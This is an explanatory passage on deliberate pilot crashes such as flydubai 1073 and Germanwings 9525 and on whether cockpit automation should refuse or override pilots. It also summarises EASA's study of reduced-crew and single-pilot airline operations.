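In every case discussed so far, the pilots were trying to keep the aircraft safe. Occasionally a pilot tries to crash one, and people then propose that software should refuse dangerous commands or take over. In the latest such event, on 30 September 2026, the co-pilot of a flydubai Boeing 737 MAX 8 allegedly attacked the captain with an axe and tried to crash the aircraft.

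### Flydubai Flight 1073

The flight left Dubai for Tel Aviv at 03:05 GMT with more than 170 passengers and crew, mostly Israelis, according to Reuters' *Explainer-What do we know about flydubai flight 1073?* (2026). Two pilots who were due to fly the return leg were also aboard.

The captain, Smit Machchhar, later described the attack from a hospital bed. When the first blow landed, he thought something had gone wrong with the aircraft's structure. He undid his seat belts, tried to block the blows with his arm, and shouted for his colleagues as he reached for the knob that opens the cockpit door. He believes he then lost consciousness for the first time (Al-Monitor, *Captain of flydubai plane describes blocking axe blows as co-pilot attacked*, 2026). The aircraft was at 34,000 feet, according to Al-Oraibi's *Smit Machchhar interview* (2026).

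Payne and Plucinska (2026) report in *Airline chiefs say can’t fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* that the aircraft fell 16,000 feet in 30 seconds. This is 32,000 feet a minute, about three times as fast as Flight 447 was falling when its captain returned to the cockpit. If the dive began at 34,000 feet and had continued at the same rate, the aircraft would have reached sea level in another 34 seconds.

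Accounts of the rescue differ. According to Payne and Plucinska, the injured captain opened the door, passengers overpowered the co-pilot, and one of them helped to steady the aircraft before a standby crew member landed it. Xinhua's *UAE says flydubai co-pilot planned suicide attack on Israel's Ben Gurion Airport* (2026) reports the account of the attorney-general of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), who mentions no passenger at the controls. In his version, the captain of the return flight noticed the cockpit door repeatedly opening and closing, went in, and subdued the co-pilot with the help of a cabin crew member and several passengers. This captain and his own co-pilot then regained control and landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia.

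Some press claims about the aircraft are much less certain. Ynet's *flydubai attacker may have shut down engines during 16,000-foot plunge, report says* (2026) cites an Italian newspaper's report that the co-pilot had disconnected the autopilot and might have shut down the engines. The evidence for a shutdown was a passenger's video in which the emergency lighting seemed to be on. In Российская газета's *Защита от дурака* (2026), the Russian military pilot Alexander Sinyugin suggested that the 737's automation had saved the flight. No published data supports this, and a 737 pilot can usually overpower the aircraft's automatic protections. The flight recorders should show who or what ended the dive.

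UAE prosecutors allege that the co-pilot, a 29-year-old Omani, planned to crash into the passenger terminal at Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion Airport and had used two earlier flights to learn the route. They say he confessed in front of his lawyer and claimed to have acted alone. They also say the 11 September 2001 attacks inspired him (Pavithran, *flydubai incident probe*). No court has tested these claims. Saudi Arabia has opened a separate air safety investigation, but no further official findings appear to have come out by early December 2026.

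### Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus A320 was cruising at 38,000 feet from Barcelona to Düsseldorf when the captain left the cockpit. Within a minute the co-pilot, now alone, had changed the altitude selected on the autopilot panel to 100 feet. The autopilot then flew a steady descent towards the French Alps, according to the BEA's final report (2016), and nobody managed to intervene.

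After the attacks of 2001, airlines had fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. Crew members outside can enter an emergency code, but a pilot inside can still deny entry, in case a hijacker has forced someone to reveal the code. The captain could not get back in. Controllers called repeatedly and got no answer, and the cockpit microphones picked up violent blows on the door. A ground proximity alarm sounded before the aircraft hit a mountainside, about ten minutes after the descent began. All 150 people aboard died.

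Flight 1073 might have ended the same way if its captain had been outside the cockpit, or if the first blow had knocked him out before he could reach the door.

### What screening can do

Payne and Plucinska report what airline executives said about the flydubai attack a week later. Michael O'Leary, the head of Ryanair, said "it's very difficult to legislate for" a "mad person in a cockpit". Carsten Spohr, the head of Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, said that no airline could offer absolute safety and that mental health screening was already robust. He added that the last comparable case was more than ten years ago.

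Spohr's last point may be too optimistic. In March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 dived into a hillside, killing 132 people. US officials told reporters that the plane's flight data suggested a deliberate act, while Chinese investigators gave no cause in their updates.

The executives are right that screening cannot find every dangerous pilot. Suppose one pilot in 100,000 is planning an attack, and a test catches nine out of ten such people but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Testing 100,000 pilots would ground about 1,000 harmless ones and still leave a one in ten chance of missing the attacker. These numbers are invented, but any test for something so rare has the same problem. Pilots who fear losing their licence also have a reason to hide an illness. The Germanwings co-pilot hid his, even though a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash.

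Acting on specific information about one pilot is easier than testing every pilot, and a previous employer may have had such information about the flydubai co-pilot. Prosecutors say that flydubai's recruitment checks found no warning signs and that he supplied a certificate of good conduct. But Ya Libnan's *FlyDubai co-pilot was previously identified as security risk* (2026) reports that, according to officials who spoke to ABC News, Oman Air had found him with extremist material in 2024, stopped him from flying and moved him to an administrative job. He later flew for Royal Air Maroc and joined flydubai in January 2026. If the officials are right, a rule requiring airlines to tell each other about such suspensions might have kept him out of the cockpit without any new test or software.

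### Should software refuse a dangerous command?

One argument for software is that better checks would still miss some people. If a hostile pilot is alone behind a locked door, nobody else can stop the aircraft from crashing. The aircraft's computers already use a terrain map and an estimate of its position to sound an alarm, so engineers could also make them reject the pilot's command or pull the aircraft up. Software of this kind is one candidate for the safety system that Macmillan (2026) calls for in *The Flydubai attack reveals the threat from within that airlines must confront*, one that relies on neither luck nor the bravery of a wounded captain and passengers.

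The Germanwings crash is the best case for taking control away from a pilot. The co-pilot entered one number, an altitude below the terrain ahead, and the autopilot flew the plane into the ground. A rule against selecting such an altitude would have blocked that method.

But he could then have pushed the nose down by hand. Flight envelope protection would not have prevented this, since it lets a pilot fly a controlled aircraft into a mountain. To prevent it, software would have to overrule hand flying as well. A pilot can also shut off the fuel or discharge the fire extinguishers into healthy engines, but crews need both controls when an engine is on fire.

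Software can detect what a pilot commands but not why. The captain of Flight 1549 deliberately descended into a river because he had no engine power, and a pilot with a fire aboard may do best to land in a field. Engineers could write exceptions for such emergencies, but a hostile pilot could then shut down both engines to trigger the exception for lost power.

Flight 1073 is weaker evidence for the argument than it first appears, because although a person caused the emergency, other people ended it. C.S. Randhawa, the president of the Federation of Indian Pilots, said the aircraft would have crashed without a third pilot, according to IANS's *Flydubai aircraft would have crashed without a third pilot* (2026). He spoke a day after the attack, before anyone had published recorder data, but he may well be right. The passengers were brave, but they were also lucky, because most flights do not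 carry a spare crew.

An automatic pull-up might have stopped the dive sooner, but somebody would still have had to remove the attacker, who had an axe, from the cockpit. A pull-up gives the people aboard more time, which would have helped on Flight 1073 because the cockpit door was open. The Germanwings captain had about ten minutes but could not get through the door. To save that flight, software would have had to keep the aircraft away from the ground and then land it.

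Engineers have already built systems that do each of these jobs, though both assume that the pilot wants to survive.

### How Garmin Autoland works

Airliners have been able to land themselves in fog since the 1960s, but their crews choose the runway and set up the approach. In 2019 the American avionics company Garmin introduced Autoland, which also does those two tasks itself. It is for small aircraft that often fly with a single pilot, whose passengers would otherwise have no one to land the plane if the pilot passed out. The FAA first certified it in 2020, on a single-engine Piper. Autoland follows rules that engineers wrote by hand.

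A passenger can start the automatic landing system by pressing a guarded button, and it can also start automatically if the pilot stops responding. For example, if the cabin loses pressure at high altitude, the pilot may soon faint, so the system descends to thicker air and checks for a response.

Autoland then goes through several steps:

1. It looks for airports within range and compares their weather, wind and runway length. The runway must have a suitable satellite-guided approach.
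2. It plans a route that avoids high ground and bad weather, and steers the aircraft along it.
3. It sets the transponder, the device that identifies the aircraft on radar, to the emergency code. A synthetic voice announces the emergency, the chosen airport and the expected landing time by radio.
4. It slows the aircraft, lowers the landing gear and lands, using a radar altimeter to measure the last few feet.
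5. It brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engine.

Passengers learn what is happening from screens and a recorded voice. Controllers hear the announcements, but Autoland does not process their replies, so they cannot give it instructions and have to clear other aircraft out of its way.

A pilot who recovers can take back control by pressing the autopilot disconnect switch. This is sensible because the pilot may only have fainted, but it also means that Autoland offers no protection against a pilot who wants to crash.

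### The first emergency landing

Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft lost cabin pressure, and Autoland engaged automatically, flew it to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed it safely.

Autoland's synthetic voice announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated. Early news reports repeated this, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious throughout. It said they chose to leave Autoland on and monitor it for several reasons, including cloud, icing, mountains and the unknown cause of the pressure loss. It also described the system as all or nothing, so the pilots could not leave some tasks to it and do the rest themselves.

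This was a good use of automation. The pilots had a machine that could fly the plane while they dealt with a difficult problem, and they could have taken over at any moment. The account comes from their employer, which has an interest in defending their decision, but the landing itself is not in doubt. One successful landing is not enough to estimate how often Autoland would fail.

The false announcement did little harm. Controllers cleared the airspace and sent emergency vehicles, which they would probably have done anyway. But the software had wrongly treated a loss of cabin pressure as a sign that the pilots could not fly. If they had been unable to switch the software off, the same mistake would have prevented two capable people from flying their own aircraft.

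Automatic landing could have had a different use on Flight 1073 if passengers had overpowered the attacker but the captain was unconscious and there was no spare crew. Соколова (2026), in *Автопилот не заменит экипаж, эксперт разобрал инцидент с рейсом Flydubai*, quotes Andrei Patrakov, the founder of a Russian flight-safety service, as saying that an ordinary autopilot cannot fully replace two pilots who are unable to fly. An emergency landing button could do much of what the autopilot can't, once somebody had brought the aircraft out of its dive. In this situation the people aboard would want the software to take over, so it wouldn't have to resist anyone.

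Building this for airliners is harder than for a small Piper, because airliners need longer runways and have more complicated systems. Airbus tested an automatic emergency diversion and landing on an A350 test aircraft in 2023, so the idea is at least technically plausible.

### Pulling up before a collision

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control for only a few seconds. The US Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in 2014 and later added it to the F-35. Fighter pilots can fly into the ground when they lose consciousness in a hard turn, which drains blood from the brain, or when they become too absorbed in a target. Such crashes had caused about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

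The system combines the aircraft's position and speed with a digital map of the terrain. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up now. As long as that path clears the ground, the system does nothing. When the margin is almost gone, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

The designers deliberately made the system wait until the last moment to act. Their first requirement was that it should do no harm, their second was that it should not get in the pilot's way, and preventing collisions came third. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

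In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 dived faster than sound while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive about 3,000 feet above the ground, and the student survived. By the early 2020s the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credited it with saving about a dozen F-16 pilots. Each case counted requires a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have died, which is easy to make when the pilot was unconscious in a supersonic dive.

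An airliner would need much more room. If an aircraft pulls out of a dive at constant speed *v* and with a constant load of *n* times gravity, the height it loses is

(*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)]

where *γ* is the dive angle. At 250 metres per second, the fall that news agencies reported on Flight 1073 corresponds to an average angle of about 40 degrees. A fighter pulling 5 g would lose about 1,200 feet in recovering from such a dive. An airliner pulling 2.5 g, the load that its structure must normally be able to withstand, would lose about 3,000 feet. It would also need time to roll level, and it might already be flying too fast for a safe pull-up.

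Software on an airliner would therefore have to act earlier, when it is harder to be sure that the pilot will not recover. Near an airport, flying low and towards the ground would not be enough to reveal an attack, because every landing aircraft does this. Prosecutors say the co-pilot of Flight 1073 wanted to hit the terminal at the airport where he was supposed to land. His approach could have looked normal until the last turn. At an approach speed of 70 metres per second, an aircraft would reach a building 500 metres from the runway in about seven seconds.

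### The override dilemma

F-16 pilots can override Auto GCAS and King Air pilots can disconnect Autoland, so a hostile pilot could too. To prevent this, engineers would have to remove the override switch and stop anyone from cutting power to the computers. But an honest crew needs that switch when the software is wrong.

Boeing patented one version of such a system in 2006. A pilot, a signal from the ground or sensors that detect force on the cockpit door could activate it. The system would then fly the aircraft to an airport and land it there, and nobody aboard could interrupt it. It would have its own power supply, out of the crew's reach. There is no public evidence that Boeing has installed it on an airliner.

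The blows on the cockpit door of the Germanwings flight could have activated this system and saved everyone, but a drunk passenger who kicked the door on another flight could take control from two healthy pilots. During an electrical fire, the crew might also be unable to cut power to the burning equipment.

False data is a more common danger. The crews of the Lufthansa A321 and of the Lion Air flight the day before the crash both recovered by switching equipment off. Satellite navigation can also supply false data. In *GPS Spoofing* (2024), OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, estimated that fake satellite signals were affecting about 1,500 flights a day, many of them around conflict zones such as the eastern Mediterranean. Some of those aircraft calculated the wrong position and gave false warnings that they were too close to the ground. A crew can look outside, check the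 other instruments and ignore such a warning. Software that responded by pulling up automatically would make the aircraft climb for no reason, perhaps towards other traffic.

A rough calculation shows how reliable the software would have to be. Airlines made about half a billion flights between 2011 and 2025, or about a billion flight hours if a typical flight lasts two hours. In that time pilots deliberately crashed at least two airliners, the Germanwings A320 and a LAM Mozambique Airlines jet whose captain locked out his co-pilot in 2013. Many people suspect the same of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 and the China Eastern crash, which would make four.

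| Over a billion flight hours | Expected number |
|---|---|
| Deliberate crashes by airline pilots | 2 to 4 |
| Crashes caused by a new system that just meets the limit for catastrophic failures | 1 |
| False interventions at the rate of the Qantas Flight 72 upset | About 36 |

A system that stopped every hostile pilot and only just met the certification limit would save more aircraft than it destroyed, but not by much. If it stopped only half of them, the benefit could disappear. The Flight 72 figure is extrapolated from one event in 28 million hours, and most false interventions would not be fatal. But the captain of that flight could pull back and regain control. Pilots would lose this protection if nobody could override the system, and a manufacturer can badly misjudge how severe a failure would be, as happened with the MAX.

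These figures give all crashes equal weight. An attack on a crowded terminal could kill many more people than an ordinary crash, which makes prevention more valuable. But terrorists could also try to trigger the system themselves, and past accident rates cannot show how often they would succeed.

### Who else could intervene

One way around the dilemma is to give the final say to someone outside the aircraft. After the Germanwings crash, Klaus-Dieter Scheurle, the head of Germany's air traffic control company, suggested that people on the ground might one day take control of an airliner in an emergency. Ground staff could look at the radar and ask the crew why the aircraft was descending. They would have a better chance than software of telling a hostile pilot from one dealing with a fire on board.

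They would also need time and a secure radio link. On the Germanwings flight they would have had about ten minutes, but the dive on Flight 1073 took 30 seconds. The link would be a new target, since a hacker or a dishonest employee on the ground might be able to reach many aircraft, whereas a hostile pilot can crash only one.

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to avoid this problem after the attacks of 2001. In his proposal, called Soft Walls, each aircraft would carry a map of forbidden areas, such as city centres, that no radio command could change in flight. As the aircraft approached one of these areas, the control system would steer it away with gradually increasing force. This could have protected the buildings that the hijackers hit. It would not have stopped a dive over open country, and a forbidden area cannot cover an airport where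 the aircraft is due to land.

Another compromise is to require two people to switch off the protection. A lone attacker could not do it, but neither could an honest pilot whose colleague had collapsed. In that case, ground staff could act as the second person if the radio worked.

The simplest option is never to leave anyone alone in the cockpit. Within days of the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended that a cabin crew member take the place of a pilot who steps out. The crew member may not notice what the remaining pilot is selecting on a panel, but can open the door to let the other pilot back in. In 2016 the regulators let airlines decide whether to keep the rule after assessing the risks, and Lufthansa and its sister airlines dropped it the following year.

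A second person in the cockpit cannot always stop a pilot who endangers the aircraft. On a Japan Airlines flight in 1982, the captain pushed the nose down just before landing, and the co-pilot and flight engineer could not restrain him in time. The aircraft hit shallow water and 24 of the 174 people aboard died. But in 2023, when an off-duty pilot sitting behind the crew of a Horizon Air flight tried to shut down both engines, the crew stopped him, got him out of the cockpit and landed safely.

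| Measure | Germanwings 9525 | Flydubai 1073 | Main new danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pull-up that no pilot can switch off | Would probably have delayed the crash, but the captain would still have been locked out | Might have ended the dive sooner | False data could override a capable crew |
| Automatic landing that nobody aboard can cancel | Could have saved the flight if something had triggered it | Could have landed if the aircraft was still controllable | A false or malicious trigger |
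| Control from the ground | About ten minutes in which to act | Probably too slow to stop the dive | One attacker could reach many aircraft |
| A second person in the cockpit | Could have opened the door | The captain was there and managed to reach the door | The second person could be the attacker |
| A landing button that a pilot can cancel | No help | Useful if no pilot had been available after the struggle | Accidental or mistaken use |

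The landing button is the easiest of these to justify because it leaves authority over the aircraft with the people aboard and also helps in medical emergencies. It does not stop an attacker who is still at the controls. The best protection now available against such an attacker is another person who can recognise what is happening and get the door open. An airline that leaves one pilot alone for hours loses much of this protection unless it finds another way to let someone in.

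## One pilot instead of two: Europe's study of smaller airline crews

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed two ways of flying airliners with fewer pilots, and both would leave one pilot alone at the controls for long periods. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, hired Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this could be as safe as flying with two. They completed their main reports in June 2025.

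### The two proposals

In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots take off and land together, but during the cruise one sleeps while the other flies alone. Each of these periods would last two to two and a half hours. In single-pilot operations, one pilot makes the whole flight with no other pilot aboard.

EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any other aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. Very long flights need three or four so that the pilots can take turns resting, as the crew of Flight 447 did. The cruise proposal might let just two pilots fly some of these routes.

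*Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the companies the researchers consulted. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus called the cruise proposal "an ambition for long haul flights". Cathay Pacific had worked with Airbus on the idea, but said in 2021 that it had not decided whether to use it.

The main attraction of smaller crews is saving labour, since airline flying is not especially dangerous for pilots. The proposals must therefore provide an equivalent level of safety. The savings are uncertain. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) expect no economic benefit from the cruise proposal unless regulators also let pilots work longer hours, and they found no sign that regulators would. Airlines would still have to pay for new equipment and training.

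Supporters can point out that airline pilots already fly alone for short periods. One pilot may leave to use the toilet, or take a "controlled rest", a nap of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit seat. European guidance then allows the napping pilot 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control. The cruise proposal would roughly triple the time alone and make it a routine part of the flight.

### How the researchers compared one pilot with two

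The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the project, and the German Aerospace Centre ran the simulator experiments. The researchers first listed a two-pilot crew's tasks, which are coordinating the flight with people outside the cockpit, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its route, and dealing with emergencies. They then worked through about two dozen scenarios, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep.

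They also reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers and surveyed pilots about illness and tiredness in the cockpit. About 6,300 people responded, and 4,161 of them gave information about incapacitation or impairment.

The manufacturers did not tell the researchers how their new equipment would work. Zon and Roelen therefore had to assume that a suitable aircraft would, for example, avoid other traffic automatically, and they could not judge how well most of the planned systems would perform.

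The subject was sensitive, and pilots' unions followed it closely. Ferraiuolo reports that EASA asked the researchers to stop updating their own website and decided they should not present the project at public events.

### If the lone pilot falls ill

Zon and Roelen put the probability that a pilot aged 55 to 65 will be suddenly and completely incapacitated at about one in a million. They give no unit, but they presumably mean per flight hour, because aviation doctors already use a similar figure. The doctors' "1% rule" accepts a 1% chance per year that a pilot will be incapacitated, which, spread over the year's 8,760 hours, is roughly one in a million per hour.

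The rule relies on a second pilot. It assumes that about a tenth of flying time is close enough to the ground for sudden incapacitation to be critical, and that the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in one such case in 100. The risk of a crash is then

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

which matches the limit for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems. If there is no second pilot, something else has to succeed in 99 of every 100 of these cases, and also cope with incapacitation during the rest of the flight.

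The cruise proposal keeps both pilots awake near the ground, where there is least time to react. At cruise, the autopilot can hold the aircraft steady for a while. In February 2024 the co-pilot of a Lufthansa A321 bound for Seville lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and the aircraft flew on safely for about ten minutes with nobody in control. But that captain was awake and trying to get back into the cockpit, whereas a sleeping pilot would need a person or a system to raise the alarm.

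A colleague usually does this fairly quickly. In a simulator study from 1971, in which pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Zon and Roelen want any replacement to do as well, but each of the options they considered has a weakness:

- Cameras can measure blinking and eyelid closure, but may be unreliable in poor light or when the pilot wears sunglasses.
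- Heart and brain monitors are intrusive, and pilots would probably refuse to wear them.
- Software could look for illogical commands, but in cruise a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch the controls for long periods.
- A button that the pilot must press regularly, as on some trains, could give false alarms or interrupt other work.
- Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, which might leave a serious problem unnoticed for almost that long. Cargo flights have no cabin crew.

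A fellow pilot can notice sweating, pale skin or a strange remark and ask a question. Such partial impairment is much more common than sudden collapse. Respondents to the survey in Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which is 2,000 times the one-in-a-million figure. This estimate is rough because the survey did not define "subtle" and the answers probably include pilots who were just very tired.

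Roelen and van Droogenbroeck also cite US accident data for the 1980s. Pilots of charter and similar flights became incapacitated in 32 recorded cases, and 32 people died, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The contrast is striking but probably somewhat exaggerated, because the accident data may omit cases in which a lone pilot recovered.

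### If the sleeping pilot has to take over

People think and react poorly just after waking, a state called sleep inertia. Earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. The crew of Flight 447 had less than four and a half minutes between the failure and the crash. Under the cruise proposal, one pilot would have faced the failure alone, and the other could have been impaired until the crash.

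*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a test of sleep inertia in an A320 simulator. The researchers wanted ten crews to fly twice each but could recruit only five, who flew once each. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. The captain then flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit.

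In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer after about 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews faced the same fire 40 minutes after a full rest period.

The newly woken crews took an average of 1.0 minute to press the engine's fire button, compared with 0.9 minutes for the other crews. They released the first extinguisher after 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0 minute. They took much longer to clear the warning completely, but that step is not urgent. However, one of the three woken pilots did not consider himself fit to act, so his captain had to do both jobs and check his own work.

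This is mildly reassuring about a familiar emergency with a clear checklist, but it offers little evidence about a confusing one. With so few crews, the study could easily have missed a large effect. Fischer and colleagues had sleep recordings for only two of the three woken pilots, and neither of those two woke from deep sleep.

Staying awake was also a problem. Four of the five captains reported high levels of fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The early start probably contributed, and the experiment's rules banned coffee and snacks. But the captains also had little to do in the quiet cockpit, and some moved around less than they wanted for fear of waking their colleague.

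The lone pilot also has to stay strapped in. Healthy pilots go slightly more than two hours between toilet visits on average, so a two-and-a-half-hour period is too long for many of them. If the lone pilot can't wait, the only person left to fly may have just woken up.

### The diversion to a closed airport

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) tested how pilots make decisions alone. Nine crews flew two scenarios in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew. The captains did not sleep but waited in a briefing room or coffee bar. The procedure still barred them from acting or helping with decisions for 15 minutes after the call to return, as a precaution against sleep inertia.

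One scenario took place off Portugal, on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew reported that a passenger felt dizzy, then that he had fainted, then that he was better, and finally that he urgently needed a hospital. Meanwhile, strong winds closed Lisbon's airport, an obvious place to land, and the lone pilot received the notice while the captain was away.

A lone pilot missed the closure notice and turned towards Lisbon. When the captain came back, the captain missed the mistake too and asked controllers for directions there. The lone pilot noticed it only when he went through the events and his reasons with the captain, and they diverted to Faro instead. In another crew, the captain chose Lisbon without noticing the closure, and that crew also changed its plan.

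A second pilot evidently does not prevent mistakes like this, but having to explain a decision to someone else gives both people another chance to notice them. In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot made an initial choice of airport before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those eight, the crew later chose a different airport.

The other scenario was a flight to San Francisco on which two hydraulic systems failed, one after the other. The lone pilots' median rating for mental workload was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario. Two of them gave the maximum rating. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot while dealing with the first failure and noticed only because an alarm sounded.

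In that scenario, three crews left the engines' reverse thrust out of their landing calculations. This made every nearby runway seem too short and pointed them to London, about an hour further away, despite the aircraft's instruction to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the omission was deliberate. Both pilots were back at work when they made the final decision, so having two people did not resolve the problem.

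In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain broke the 15-minute rule by helping before the time was up. Several pilots called the rule artificial, and a captain would probably not wait to help during a double hydraulic failure. But people who have just woken up are poor judges of their own alertness, so letting them decide when they are ready is risky.

Neither scenario included a comparison flight with two pilots on duty throughout, so the experiment cannot show how much danger flying alone adds. NASA researchers had made that comparison in a Boeing 737 simulator several years earlier. Pilots reported a much higher workload and said flying alone was less safe, although they coped with the failures.

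### A sudden loss of cabin pressure

The difference between one pilot and two is clearest in emergencies that leave only seconds to act. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds.

| | Two pilots awake | One awake, one asleep |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 seconds | Both put on oxygen masks | The lone pilot puts on a mask; the other has to wake up, understand the danger and do the same |
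| Emergency descent | One flies while the other calls controllers and follows the checklist | The lone pilot checks that the automatic descent has started, calls controllers and tries to reach the other pilot |
| If one pilot passes out | The other can continue | If it is the lone pilot, perhaps nobody can act |
| Choosing an airport | Both compare the options | The lone pilot may have to choose alone, because the other may be impaired for up to 35 minutes |

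Suppose that an awake pilot fails to put on an oxygen mask in time once in 100 cases, and a sleeping pilot half the time. With two pilots awake, both fail in one case in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). With one asleep, both fail in one case in 200 (1/100 × 1/2), 50 times as often. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the pilots' mistakes are independent, but two pilots can make the same mistake. On a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in 2005, both pilots misunderstood a pressure warning and passed out, and all 121 people aboard died.

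An automatic emergency descent, which some aircraft already have, would help in either case. At 6,000 feet a minute, the aircraft would reach 10,000 feet in about four minutes, where unconscious pilots might recover. Automation like this is worth having whether or not airlines remove a pilot.

### What a second pilot adds

Pilots check each other's actions and decisions, a routine they call cross-checking. For example, one pilot reads back an altitude and the other looks at the panel, and they agree before one of them shuts down an engine. A pilot flying alone can only check their own work, and someone who has misread a message may well misread it again.

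Software could take over some of this. It could check a chosen airport against the latest closure notices, which would have caught the Lisbon mistake. It could also enter a hydraulic failure into the landing calculation, or check that a pilot is about to shut down the correct engine. Pilots in the A350 experiment asked for tools like these.

Such checks work for problems their designers foresaw. Zon and Roelen think current technology certainly cannot check every task and decision, and they found no solution that makes up for losing the second pilot's checks. A second pilot can question a plan for a reason nobody has programmed, such as a vague report from the cabin that the other pilot has taken too lightly.

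A second pilot can also talk to controllers, look up weather or follow a long checklist while the first flies. If the aircraft's automation still works after the failure, one person may manage all this for a while, as most of the A350 pilots did. Several said it would have been much harder in an older aircraft or without the autopilot.

### What the researchers concluded

Zon and Roelen concluded that the cruise proposal, known as eMCO, could not yet be shown to be as safe as normal crew operations. They named detecting pilot incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia as the main difficulties.

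This is weaker than a finding that the proposal is dangerous. The researchers did not estimate how many more accidents the proposal would cause, and their experiments were too small to support an estimate. Several of their important figures, including the 90 seconds and the 35 minutes, come from earlier work. But whoever wants to change the rules has the burden of proof, and nobody had met it.

The conclusion also applies to cockpits as they are now. EASA begins its own version with "With the current cockpit design taken as a reference". A new cockpit might do better, but its manufacturer would have to show how.

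Flying the whole way with one pilot is much harder to justify. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck considered four versions:

- Airlines could use today's aircraft unchanged. They reject this because the smaller aircraft that one pilot may fly now have to meet lower safety standards.
- A flight attendant or other employee could act as a backup pilot, but would need regular practice.
- Automation could replace the second pilot. It would have to detect incapacitation almost instantly near the ground, and then complete or abandon a take-off, choose an airport and land.
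- A pilot on the ground could help several flights at once. This would need a secure and reliable radio link, and the ground pilot might be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded.

An aircraft that met the requirements for automation could fly itself. The pilot aboard would mostly watch it and wait for an emergency, which is the job Bainbridge thought people do badly.

### Manufacturers, unions and critics

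Manufacturers can reasonably object to the comparison with current cockpits, because they never proposed removing a pilot without changing anything else. In its 2022 presentation, Airbus listed aims that included detecting drowsiness, reducing workload, helping with failures and making a toilet break possible. The researchers could not give the equipment credit for this, largely because they lacked detail about how it would achieve these aims. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, but they cannot expect a regulator to approve equipment it has been unable to assess.

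A better argument for the manufacturers is that second pilots are unreliable checkers. The three pilots on Asiana Flight 214 failed to watch the airspeed, and neither co-pilot on Flight 447 mentioned the stall warning. Software that monitors the airspeed continuously could do better at that task. This is a strong case for adding the software, but to remove the pilot as well, a manufacturer would have to show that the software also prevents the accidents that the pilot now prevents.

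Pilots' unions had opposed both proposals before the study began. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, as saying "our safety concerns are real, substantiated, and now supported by science", though IFALPA accepted that the study was "not a final verdict". Unions want to protect jobs, just as manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but the researchers largely agreed with the unions on incapacitation and cross-checking.

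*Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), published by the US pilots' union ALPA, warns that a lone pilot who suddenly loses consciousness might be unable to wake the other pilot. It holds that the cruise proposal needs a new way of assessing medical risk before large aircraft can use it. The argument is sound, but it is not independent support for the European study, because it follows a journal article by Simons and colleagues (2025), and Ries Simons also worked on the study's report about incapacitation.

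Pilots in the A350 experiment raised a more practical objection. If an airline planned a long flight around these rest periods, waking a colleague could make the crew run out of permitted working hours before reaching the destination. A first officer might then hesitate to wake the captain over a passenger who only felt dizzy. Crews who called for help early in that scenario tended to have less work to do alone, so the limit on hours would discourage what seems the safer choice.

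Airlines flying with one pilot would also need a new way to train captains, who now spend years learning beside more experienced colleagues. Bainbridge had the same worry about training plant operators.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

In response to the study, EASA is now concentrating its rulemaking on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. What it calls a "smart cockpit" would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and protect against security threats. The agency will consider smaller crews only if this equipment proves its benefit in normal two-pilot service. As of December 2026, no European rule appears to allow either proposal for large airliners, and US airlines must still have at least two pilots on every flight.

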